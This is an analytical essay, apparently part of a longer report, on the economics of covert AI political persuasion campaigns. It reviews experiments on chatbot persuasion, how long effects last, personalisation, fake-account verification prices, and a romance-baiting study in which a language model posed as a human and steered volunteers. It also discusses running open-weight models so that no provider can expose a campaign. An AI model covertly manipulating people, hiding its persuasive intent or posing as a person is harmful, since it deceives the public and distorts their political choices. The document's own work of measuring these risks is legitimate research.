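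Each model played eight characters, among them a sarcastic far-right one and an empathetic moderate. As each character, it replied to 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. It also replied to the comment that had changed the original poster's mind. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The models averaged between 4.1 and 4.4 on a five-point scale for keeping to the assigned style, tone and stance when the grader saw only the character and the reply. The choice of model made little difference compared with the choice of character.

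Qwen3, one of the four models tested, assigned these grades, including those for its own replies, and Olejnik used no human raters to check them. The study also didn't measure whether the replies persuaded anyone, and one result suggests they might not have. Between 42% and 64% of the far-left and far-right characters' replies to original posts were strongly ideological, depending on the model. When the characters had to rebut a counter-argument, the range rose to 69–85%. Such replies may suit an operator who wants to start arguments, but they seem a poor way to persuade a doubtful stranger.

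Olejnik gives no cost in dollars. As a rough estimate, if a $4,000 computer generates 30 tokens a second and handles one conversation at a time, it would take about two minutes to generate the 3,500 output tokens of the worked conversation. It could therefore handle about 740 conversations a day, or 270,000 a year. If the operator replaces the computer after a year, the hardware costs 1.5 cents per conversation. Electricity adds about a twentieth of a cent, assuming 100 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

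On these invented figures, the laptop costs about three times as much per conversation as GPT-6 Luna. It would pay for itself after about 39,000 conversations compared with Sol. Compared with Luna, it would take about 860,000 conversations, or more than three years of running day and night. Data-centre chips, which can serve many conversations at once, would greatly reduce the cost, as would renting an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. The cheapest of the 318 models in Du's March 2026 survey cost one cent per million tokens. At that price, the worked conversation would cost about 0.04 cents.

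An operator who only wants cheap replies therefore has little need to own a computer. The stronger reason to own one, which Olejnik emphasises, is secrecy, because no provider can then expose the campaign. TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* describes how Olejnik and several co-authors have since simulated entire influence campaigns with open-weight models.

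An operator who uses an open-weight model for secrecy gives up some quality. Gundlach and colleagues, citing earlier work, say open-weight models trail frontier models by a few months to a year, which is consistent with the four to ten months in the newer comparisons described earlier. In their own data, which run to November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models made the fewest errors. Models that can run on a laptop probably trail by longer, because these comparisons cover the best open-weight models, some of which, Olejnik notes, have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

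### What a fake account costs

A covert campaign also needs accounts to send messages from. Most platforms try to confirm that a person is behind a new account by texting a code to a phone number. Sellers in an international grey market get around this check by keeping thousands of SIM cards and receiving the codes for their customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

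According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the researchers identified 17 sellers, narrowed them to the ten with the most web traffic, and built the index from four at a time. The averages below cover the year to July 2025.

| Country | Average across platforms | Platform | Average across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
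| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A seller can use one card for hundreds of platforms, recovering its cost on the popular ones and making a profit on the rest. Researchers have found a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Verifying that many accounts would cost $114 at the average price for X.

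Verification is only the first expense, and it doesn't always work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from cheap virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. At the lower success rate, a buyer who also pays for failed attempts at 8 cents each spends 38 cents per working account. The operator must then make the account look as if a real person uses it, and replace it when the platform removes it.

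The team also looked at prices for fake accounts on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the team found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. This is probably because people on the two messaging apps can see which country an account's phone number comes from, so anyone posing as a local has to buy a local number. On Facebook, most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

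That explanation fits the pattern well, but the prices don't show who was buying. Fraudsters may also be busier around elections, and so may domestic parties that want to look more popular than they are. The index may also miss some of the most important buyers. Anton Dek, one of the study's leaders, points out that state operators often use their own infrastructure, although the team suspects they outsource some of the work to smaller sellers.

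Calculating the account cost A from these prices requires a guess at how many people each account engages before the platform removes it. If an account can approach a hundred strangers and one answers, each engaged person uses up one account. At the average US price, A is then $0.26, close to the invented $0.20, and a lasting change costs $112. At the average WhatsApp price, a lasting change costs $143, and the 15% rise before an election adds $6. At Japan's average price, it costs $299. On a messaging app or in a country with expensive SIM cards, the phone number can therefore add more to the cost than switching from the cheapest model to the best.

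## Experiments on how far one conversation moves opinion

Estimates of E, the immediate effect of a conversation, come from survey experiments that nearly all follow the same plan. Paid participants, often recruited through Prolific, give their opinion on an issue, exchange messages for about ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then give their opinion again. A control group instead watches an unrelated video or chats about something harmless. Researchers assign participants to groups at random, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards is the effect of the persuasion.

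### Policies move more easily than votes

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 10,417 people in total. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Support for the policy rose by about 13 percentage points. On an average of three immigration questions, each with a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.363 points, and a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case moved them by 0.349. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human or identified itself as an AI made no measurable difference.

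The second experiment covered three policies and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot and the advertisements won over about the same share of people, but the advertisements moved opinion slightly more on the five-point scale.

Newer models have been more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Four models from mid-2025 raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. When they argued against a higher minimum wage, they moved 13.6% of people, compared with an estimated 5.9% for an advertisement. Some of the improvement over older chatbots may come from length, because the newer ones wrote a median of 614 words per conversation and the older ones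 fewer than 300.

In a second round, four models argued against whatever each participant believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. All four did better when they argued for the liberal position (17% to 26%) than for the conservative one (8% to 12%). Different people heard each position, so the gap may have more to do with the listeners than with the arguments.

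Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) mainly studied repeated contact in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, but they also had some participants hold one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income. The share who agreed with the chatbot about a payment of $1,500 a month rose by 21 percentage points. The researchers chose the topic partly because few Americans have settled views on it.

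People know presidential candidates much better, and voters' choices between them are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate after talking to the chatbot that supported that candidate than after talking to the one that supported the rival.

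| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures are too high to use as E because they add together the effects of two chatbots. Comparing each person's answers before and after the conversation gives effects of 1.4 to 2.1 points in the United States and 5.0 to 7.2 in Canada, about two-thirds of the values in the table. If the same ratio applies to Poland, the effect there was roughly 4 to 6 points.

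The American chatbots also raised how likely their own candidate's supporters said they were to vote, by 2.4 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The cost per lasting change does not account for this kind of gain.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

By far the largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), the subject of the University of Oxford announcement mentioned earlier. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 issues with 76,977 participants in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the average conversation moved their rating 9.4 points.

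That is a change in average agreement, not in the share of people who hold a view. Two of the studies above report both, which allows a rough conversion. Chen and colleagues measured a shift of 0.363 points, or 9% of the scale's range, alongside a 13-point rise in support for one of the policies. Velez and colleagues measured a shift of 12% of the range alongside a 21-point rise. If shares generally move 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as averages, 9.4 points on the scale correspond to a change of 13 to 16 percentage points in the share.

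Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the chatbots independently. The table gives the extra persuasion from each, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 6.1 to 6.9 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
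| Persuasion training, leading closed models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

A tenfold increase in computing power, the study's measure of model size, is forecast to increase persuasion by about 15% in models beyond those tested. GPT-6.2 Astra would need the same advantage over GPT-6 Luna to justify its price in the invented campaign. But size is an unreliable guide to persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points because OpenAI had trained the later one further. Among the closed models in the study, size had no reliable effect.

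The researchers also tried giving the model eight different sets of instructions. The most effective told it to supply facts and evidence. Telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values and asking at length about their views before arguing all worked less well, and some did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

This result may not carry over to newer models. Chen and colleagues reused the facts-and-evidence instruction in their 2026 benchmark and found no benefit overall. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

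### Training a model to persuade

Persuasion training means further training a finished model on records of which conversations changed people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, with no significant gain. In the second, another model, trained to predict changes of opinion, chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. With this selection step, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, persuaded people about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

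Generating 12 drafts instead of one would add about two cents to a ten-exchange conversation at GPT-6 Luna's prices, not counting the cost of scoring them. Collecting the training data costs far more, because the predicting model was trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. At nine minutes each and £12 an hour, the rate the same group paid in a later study, their time would have cost about £100,000, or £1 per person in a campaign that engaged 100,000 people. In the invented campaign, a gain of 2.3 points on 7.3 is worth only about 87 cents per person, so persuasion training would lose money unless the campaign were much larger.

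An operator who obtained someone else's data would avoid most of this expense. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released only 24 transcripts from their nearly 19,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, forbids sharing the rest, partly because people could use transcripts labelled with their outcomes to train persuasive models.

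A smaller study found a different kind of training effective. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, an experiment with 835 people, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that training a small Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. The comparison model was trained on conspiracy websites, so it was probably easy to beat, and participants read fixed texts instead of holding a conversation. GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, so the experiment may have left little room for persuasion of any kind.

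### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive in the *Science* study also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. For the later version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. Training the open-weight models to be more persuasive by selecting replies lowered their accuracy by about two percentage points.

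The researchers also estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal information would move the average person 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.1 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, predicted persuasion much better. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that true and false claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were poor at telling them apart, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

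Factual claims appear to help a chatbot persuade, at least in some settings. In the Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues, barring the chatbot from using facts and evidence cut its effect on support for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same ban made no clear difference to support for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

A campaign therefore does not need to lie to persuade, and lying deliberately doesn't appear to help. But a campaign that pushes its chatbot to produce as many arguments as possible will probably spread falsehoods anyway, in private conversations that fact-checkers cannot see.

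### What personal information is worth

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it knows whom it is talking to. The best-known evidence for a large effect comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people each had a short online debate with either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

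With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of bringing someone closer to its side than a human opponent without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts either, its odds were 22% higher than the human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second suggests that the six facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

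Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal information produced a gain of only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. They tried putting the information in the model's instructions, training the model on it and using it to select replies. No method gained more than one point in any experiment.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The estimate of 81% is very imprecise, with a 95% range from 26% to 161%, because only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues also had no comparison group that skipped the debate. They told participants which side to argue for, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts, people tended to become more attached to the side they defended. Much of the reported advantage may therefore come from avoiding that reaction, which is less likely when a chatbot talks to someone about an opinion they already hold. GPT-4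 was also limited to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one.

Other experiments also point to a small gain from personalisation. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of personalised and unpersonalised chatbots on stated vote. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people rated messages that matched their political ideology as more persuasive. But Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely match a message's actual effect on opinions.

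Unlike targeting by profile, answering what a person has just said requires no data beyond the conversation. The *Science* study found that conversations moved people about 50% more than a static message did. (The paper puts GPT-4o's advantage at 41%, but its figures imply 48%.) A smaller study by Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

Some of the advantage of a conversation must come from the amount of material, since nine minutes of chat contains far more than 200 words of text. The 2026 study gives some indication of how much. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted some chatbots to the length and speed of human typing. These chatbots still answered each message and had as many turns, but their effect fell by 4.2 points, which is more than the whole gap between conversation and static message in the earlier study.

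The invented campaign spends $2.75 per engaged person. A gain of 0.4 points on 8.5 from using profile data makes each conversation 5% more effective, so the campaign should pay at most 14 cents per person for the data. Even a one-point gain would be worth only 32 cents. Holding a conversation instead of sending a static message is worth much more than profile data, but the static message would still be the better buy if it cost less than about $1.80 per reader.

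### Chatbots against paid human persuaders

The earlier cost comparisons between models and human workers assumed that both were equally persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an online quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding, tried to steer them towards a particular answer. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. When the promoted answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

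These percentages can't serve as values of E because they measure quiz answers rather than political opinions, and because some people would have chosen the promoted answer anyway. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants with no special skill.

For their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much more skilled people to compete with the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. The effects below are again in points on a 100-point scale.

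| Persuader | Base pay per hour | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | £12 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | £30 | 9.7 |
| AI models | n/a | 13.9 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average. This is most likely because the models made so many checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, that number fell to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

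The advantage extended to small donations. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

When canvassers and models were compared directly, the canvassers had only about 54% of the models' effect. If the same were true of the $2.00-a-conversation worker in the invented campaign, the cost of a lasting change with human labour would rise from $188 to about $350, and the saving from automation would rise from 41% to 68%.

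### How much remains after weeks or months

Several studies contacted their participants again, which gives estimates of S, the share of the effect that lasts.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues (views of social media) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
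| Lin and colleagues (United States) | More than 1 month | About 33% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The first row comes from a side experiment in which participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 scale points to 0.206 and the video's from 0.349 to 0.196, so the chatbot's effect was no more durable than the video's. The figure for the American election comes from a referee's comments in the peer review file for the study by Lin and colleagues, which was earlier titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

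The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months.

The persuasive effect doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 60% of it disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet 14% remained. Most of the loss probably happens in the first few weeks, although this comparison combines different studies, models and issues. Follow-ups also miss people who don't return, and only 3,412 of the 5,198 participants in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues completed the later survey.

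### What paid participants cannot show

Researchers paid participants for their attention and often screened out people who wouldn't write properly or engage with the task. A referee for the study of candidate choice warned that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, and that distraction, cynicism or reluctance could weaken the effect in a real campaign.

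The cost formula counts anyone who replies once as engaged, but the experiments measure something closer to the effect of a complete conversation, often six or seven turns long. A stranger who replies "who is this?" and then stops costs the campaign as much to recruit as someone who finishes the conversation, but hears almost none of the argument. The field discount, G, therefore has to account for people who drop out early as well as for inattention.

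Participants also heard from only one side. In an election, the other party can reply or run its own chatbot, and the voter's friends may already favor it. If both sides persuaded the same people equally well, the effects might largely cancel out, even if each campaign's own experiment showed a large effect.

Participants in the study of candidate choice also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A covert campaign may have to be more careful, which could make it less effective. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which telling models to hide their persuasive intent substantially reduced the share of people who chose sponsored products, to 40.7%. That was still well above the 26.8% who chose them when the chatbot merely listed them first.

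Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This can't explain the whole effect, because they would have little reason to do so again in a survey ten months later. But it could inflate the immediate measurement, making E too high and S too low. The cost formula uses their product, which would be less affected.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods should hold up better outside the laboratory than absolute effect sizes. If so, the experiments are better evidence that conversations outperform static messages, or that profiles add little, than that any particular campaign would change 15 minds in every hundred.

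### Reasonable values for E and S

For policies on which many people have no firm view, a value of E between 10 and 20 percentage points is defensible, with 15 as a middle estimate. Some results fall outside that range. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 26 points when it argued for liberal positions, and Grok 4 moved it by 8 points when it argued for conservative ones. For the choice between well-known candidates in a national election, 2 to 7 points is more realistic.

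For a change that lasts about a month, S is probably between 0.35 and 0.6, and 0.45 is a reasonable middle value. This estimate is based mostly on changes in average agreement, so a change in the share of people who hold a view could fade somewhat faster or slower.

The table puts these values into the invented campaign and leaves its other values, including the field discount of 0.5, unchanged.

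| Outcome | E (percentage points) | S | Cost per lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy view, favourable to the campaign | 20 | 0.60 | $46 |
| Policy view, middle estimate | 15 | 0.45 | $81 |
| Policy view, unfavourable | 10 | 0.35 | $157 |
| Vote choice, favourable | 7 | 0.60 | $131 |
| Vote choice, unfavourable | 2 | 0.35 | $786 |

If the campaign needs the change to last most of a year, the only long follow-up suggests an S of about 0.14. The middle estimate for a policy view then rises from $81 to $262.

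## Evidence on conversations that last for weeks

The experiments behind E and S gave each person a single chat, but a campaign could keep its chatbot in touch with someone for a month. Longer contact could plausibly persuade people more. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay, argues that persuaders' main constraint is time with each person, and that friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than brief contact with strangers does. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add that long, repeated contact could let a model tailor itself to one person to an unprecedented degree. Trials lasting from five days to eight weeks have since tested parts of this reasoning, though few measured political opinions.

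### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The closest evidence comes from Velez and colleagues, who built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday questions. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot worked normally for four weeks and then began to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It was told to make at most one brief remark per conversation, and only when the subject fitted. The other voters kept the ordinary version, and at the end 632 of them had the single open conversation that raised agreement by 21 percentage points.

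Eight weeks of quiet argument raised agreement by an estimated 1 point, with a 95% range from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain. On a more precise three-question index, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero and about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

Most participants saw very little of the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and after five weeks a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics, which brought the share to 60% by the end. On average, people saw basic income mentioned in two or three conversations over the eight weeks. The sentences on the subject totaled about 54 words each time, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

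The argument's rarity explains only part of the gap. Among people who did hear it, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Compared with the control group, participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This test involved slipping remarks into an assistant that people use for other things. A campaign whose chatbot argued about politics every day would deliver far more of its message to people who kept using it.

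### A week with a stranger

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which a scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners they believed to be human. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 3.7.

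On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) complied with the model's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human's. Volunteers also reported trusting the model more than the human, and they sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages.

With so few people, the compliance figures are very uncertain. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which could account for some of the gap in compliance, and real scammers have months of practice that the human partners lacked. The researchers measured trust in each partner only at the end, so they can't tell whether it grew day by day. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than giving up a political opinion.

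### Attachment to companion chatbots

Larger trials have followed how people's feelings towards a chatbot change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, for instance in its use of humour and simulated emotion. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

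By contrast, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, although most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues also assigned some people to discuss personal matters and others to discuss British policy debates. The personal group relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more on average, and the gap widened over the month. Attachment therefore seems to grow more in personal conversations, which leave little room for a campaign's message.

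Stored personal information matters less than Jones and Bergen's argument suggests. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model a memory of earlier chats made no difference to how likeable or engaging people found it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close it seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. Familiarity can develop quickly, at least among people who are used to AI companions. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 such people an unfamiliar chatbot, and by the third week the way they saw it had moved significantly closer to the way they saw their own companion.

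None of this shows that becoming attached to a chatbot makes people agree with it. In the basic-income experiment, people who already trusted the chatbot changed their views slightly more than those who didn't (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether effects add up

In seven weekly surveys, Velez and colleagues found no sign that the treated group's views were steadily diverging from the others', as they would have if the effects of the quiet arguments had accumulated. They also compared people whose earlier chats had offered many natural openings for the arguments with people whose chats had offered few. The first group received 2.4 times as many arguments, but their views shifted no more than the second group's.

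Their data contain signs that the effect faded. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last seven days. The effect of each remark may have worn off within days, although the researchers warn that these groups could differ in other ways. In their side experiment on social media, the effect was no longer detectable after nine weeks.

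An older experiment with television had a similar outcome. According to the journalism magazine CJR (2022), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid more than 300 regular Fox News viewers in 2020 to watch CNN instead, and the viewers watched it for nearly six hours a week. After almost four weeks they were still firmly conservative, but they were more supportive of voting by mail and thought less well of Donald Trump. Two months after the study, most had stopped watching CNN and the changes had faded.

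*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), however, reports that people recovered less from manipulative replies after repeated exposure, and suggests that the effects may be cumulative. The finding is an association, and it concerns compliance and trust, not political views.

We still lack an experiment that randomly assigns people to one open argument or to thirty. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with a public dataset of Italian adults who each debated one topic, such as climate change, with the same model in four weekly sessions. After each session, participants reported how much they thought their opinion had changed. But the study had no group that skipped the debates, so even a steady rise in reported change would be hard to interpret.

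The evidence is too thin to support a general rule, but my best reading is that effects fade once contact stops and that the effects of a few brief remarks don't accumulate. Daily open argument remains untested.

### How many people stay

A campaign also has to keep people talking, and the trials give some idea of how many people drop out. The table includes *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial.

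| Study | Length | Started | Finished | Approximate loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | 7 days | 32 | 69% | 31% |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | 183 | 85% | 5% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 89% | 3% |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 4 weekly sessions | 2,644 | 31% | 25% |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | 3,160 | 81% | 3% |

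The low dropout rates partly reflect screening and pay. Velez and colleagues excluded more than a quarter of the people who enrolled, mostly for inactivity, before the eight weeks began. Of everyone who enrolled, 58% finished. Those who remained after screening could earn up to about $56 for using the chatbot and answering surveys. Akbulut and colleagues paid about $47 for five daily sessions, and paying people $15 an hour to watch CNN for a month cost nearly $360 per viewer. Some of that money paid for survey answers, but these sums are far larger than the cost of running a cheap model.

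Some people who choose to use a chatbot also stop using it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of the companion service Character.AI and heard from 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Strangers who never asked for a conversation would presumably stop much sooner.

### A thousand people for thirty days

Suppose 1,000 people start talking to a campaign's chatbot. Each person sends ten messages a day and receives ten replies, and at the end of each week 30% of those remaining leave. The 30% is a guess, slightly worse than the loss among the Italian participants. After four weeks of losses, 240 people are left on day 30.

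Each day then resembles the ten-exchange conversation priced earlier, with the addition of a 300-token summary of previous days, which the model rewrites once a day. At the same list prices and without caching, a day costs 0.6 cents per person on GPT-6 Luna, 12 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol and 48 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra. All 30 days cost 18 cents per person on Luna. They would cost $1.94 if the software sent the whole month's transcript with every reply instead of the summary.

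Supervision adds 20 cents per person per day if a worker paid $6 an hour spends two minutes a day on each transcript. It adds 90 cents if someone approves every reply, at the nine cents per draft used earlier for social media posts.

The 1,000 people who start take part for a total of 18,211 days. That is 18 days per person who starts but 76 per person who finishes, because the campaign also pays for the days that dropouts take part before leaving.

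| Arrangement | Cost per starter | Cost per finisher |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, unsupervised | $0.11 | $0.46 |
| Sol, unsupervised | $2.20 | $9.17 |
| Astra, unsupervised | $8.81 | $36.68 |
| Luna, with a daily check | $3.75 | $15.63 |
| Luna, with every reply approved | $16.50 | $68.72 |

Recruitment is missing from these figures. If it costs R dollars to get one person to start and a share d of the remaining people leaves each week, the recruitment cost per finisher is

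**R / (1 − d)⁴**

The next table uses the invented recruitment cost of $2.00.

| Weekly loss | Finishers per 1,000 starters | Luna, per finisher | Recruitment, per finisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 885 | $0.19 | $2.26 |
| 10% | 656 | $0.23 | $3.05 |
| 30% | 240 | $0.46 | $8.33 |
| 50% | 63 | $1.28 | $32.00 |

An unsupervised month of conversation on Luna would add little to the invented campaign's costs. Even if the month persuaded people no better than one chat, the cost per lasting change would rise only from $110 to $112. A daily check would raise it to $258, and approval of every reply would raise it to $768.

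The gain may be just as modest. If daily contact only stops the effect from fading in the 240 people who stay, the cost falls to about $91. If people instead changed their minds only by the end of the month, the campaign would have to lastingly persuade about 11% of finishers to match the single chat, which lastingly persuades 2.5% of the people who start it. Finishers may also be people who agreed from the beginning, in which case the campaign would spend the month talking to existing supporters.

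### Why scammers can afford the time

Romance scammers keep up conversations like these because the money from one victim covers the cost of many failed attempts. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making first contact and building trust. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If only one in a thousand people who started a conversation lost $50,000, the scammers would take in an average of $50 per person, three times the cost of having a human approve every reply sent to them for as long as they stay.

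A political operator receives no money from the people it persuades. Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, so an operator who could campaign openly would have little reason to pay more. In the invented campaign, one in forty people who start a conversation has a lasting change of mind. At $100 per persuaded voter, the operator could justify spending $2.50 on each person who starts, but set-up, accounts and recruitment already cost $2.70. An operator who can't advertise openly might accept a higher price, but it would still need outside funding, whereas a scam can expand using the money it takes from victims.

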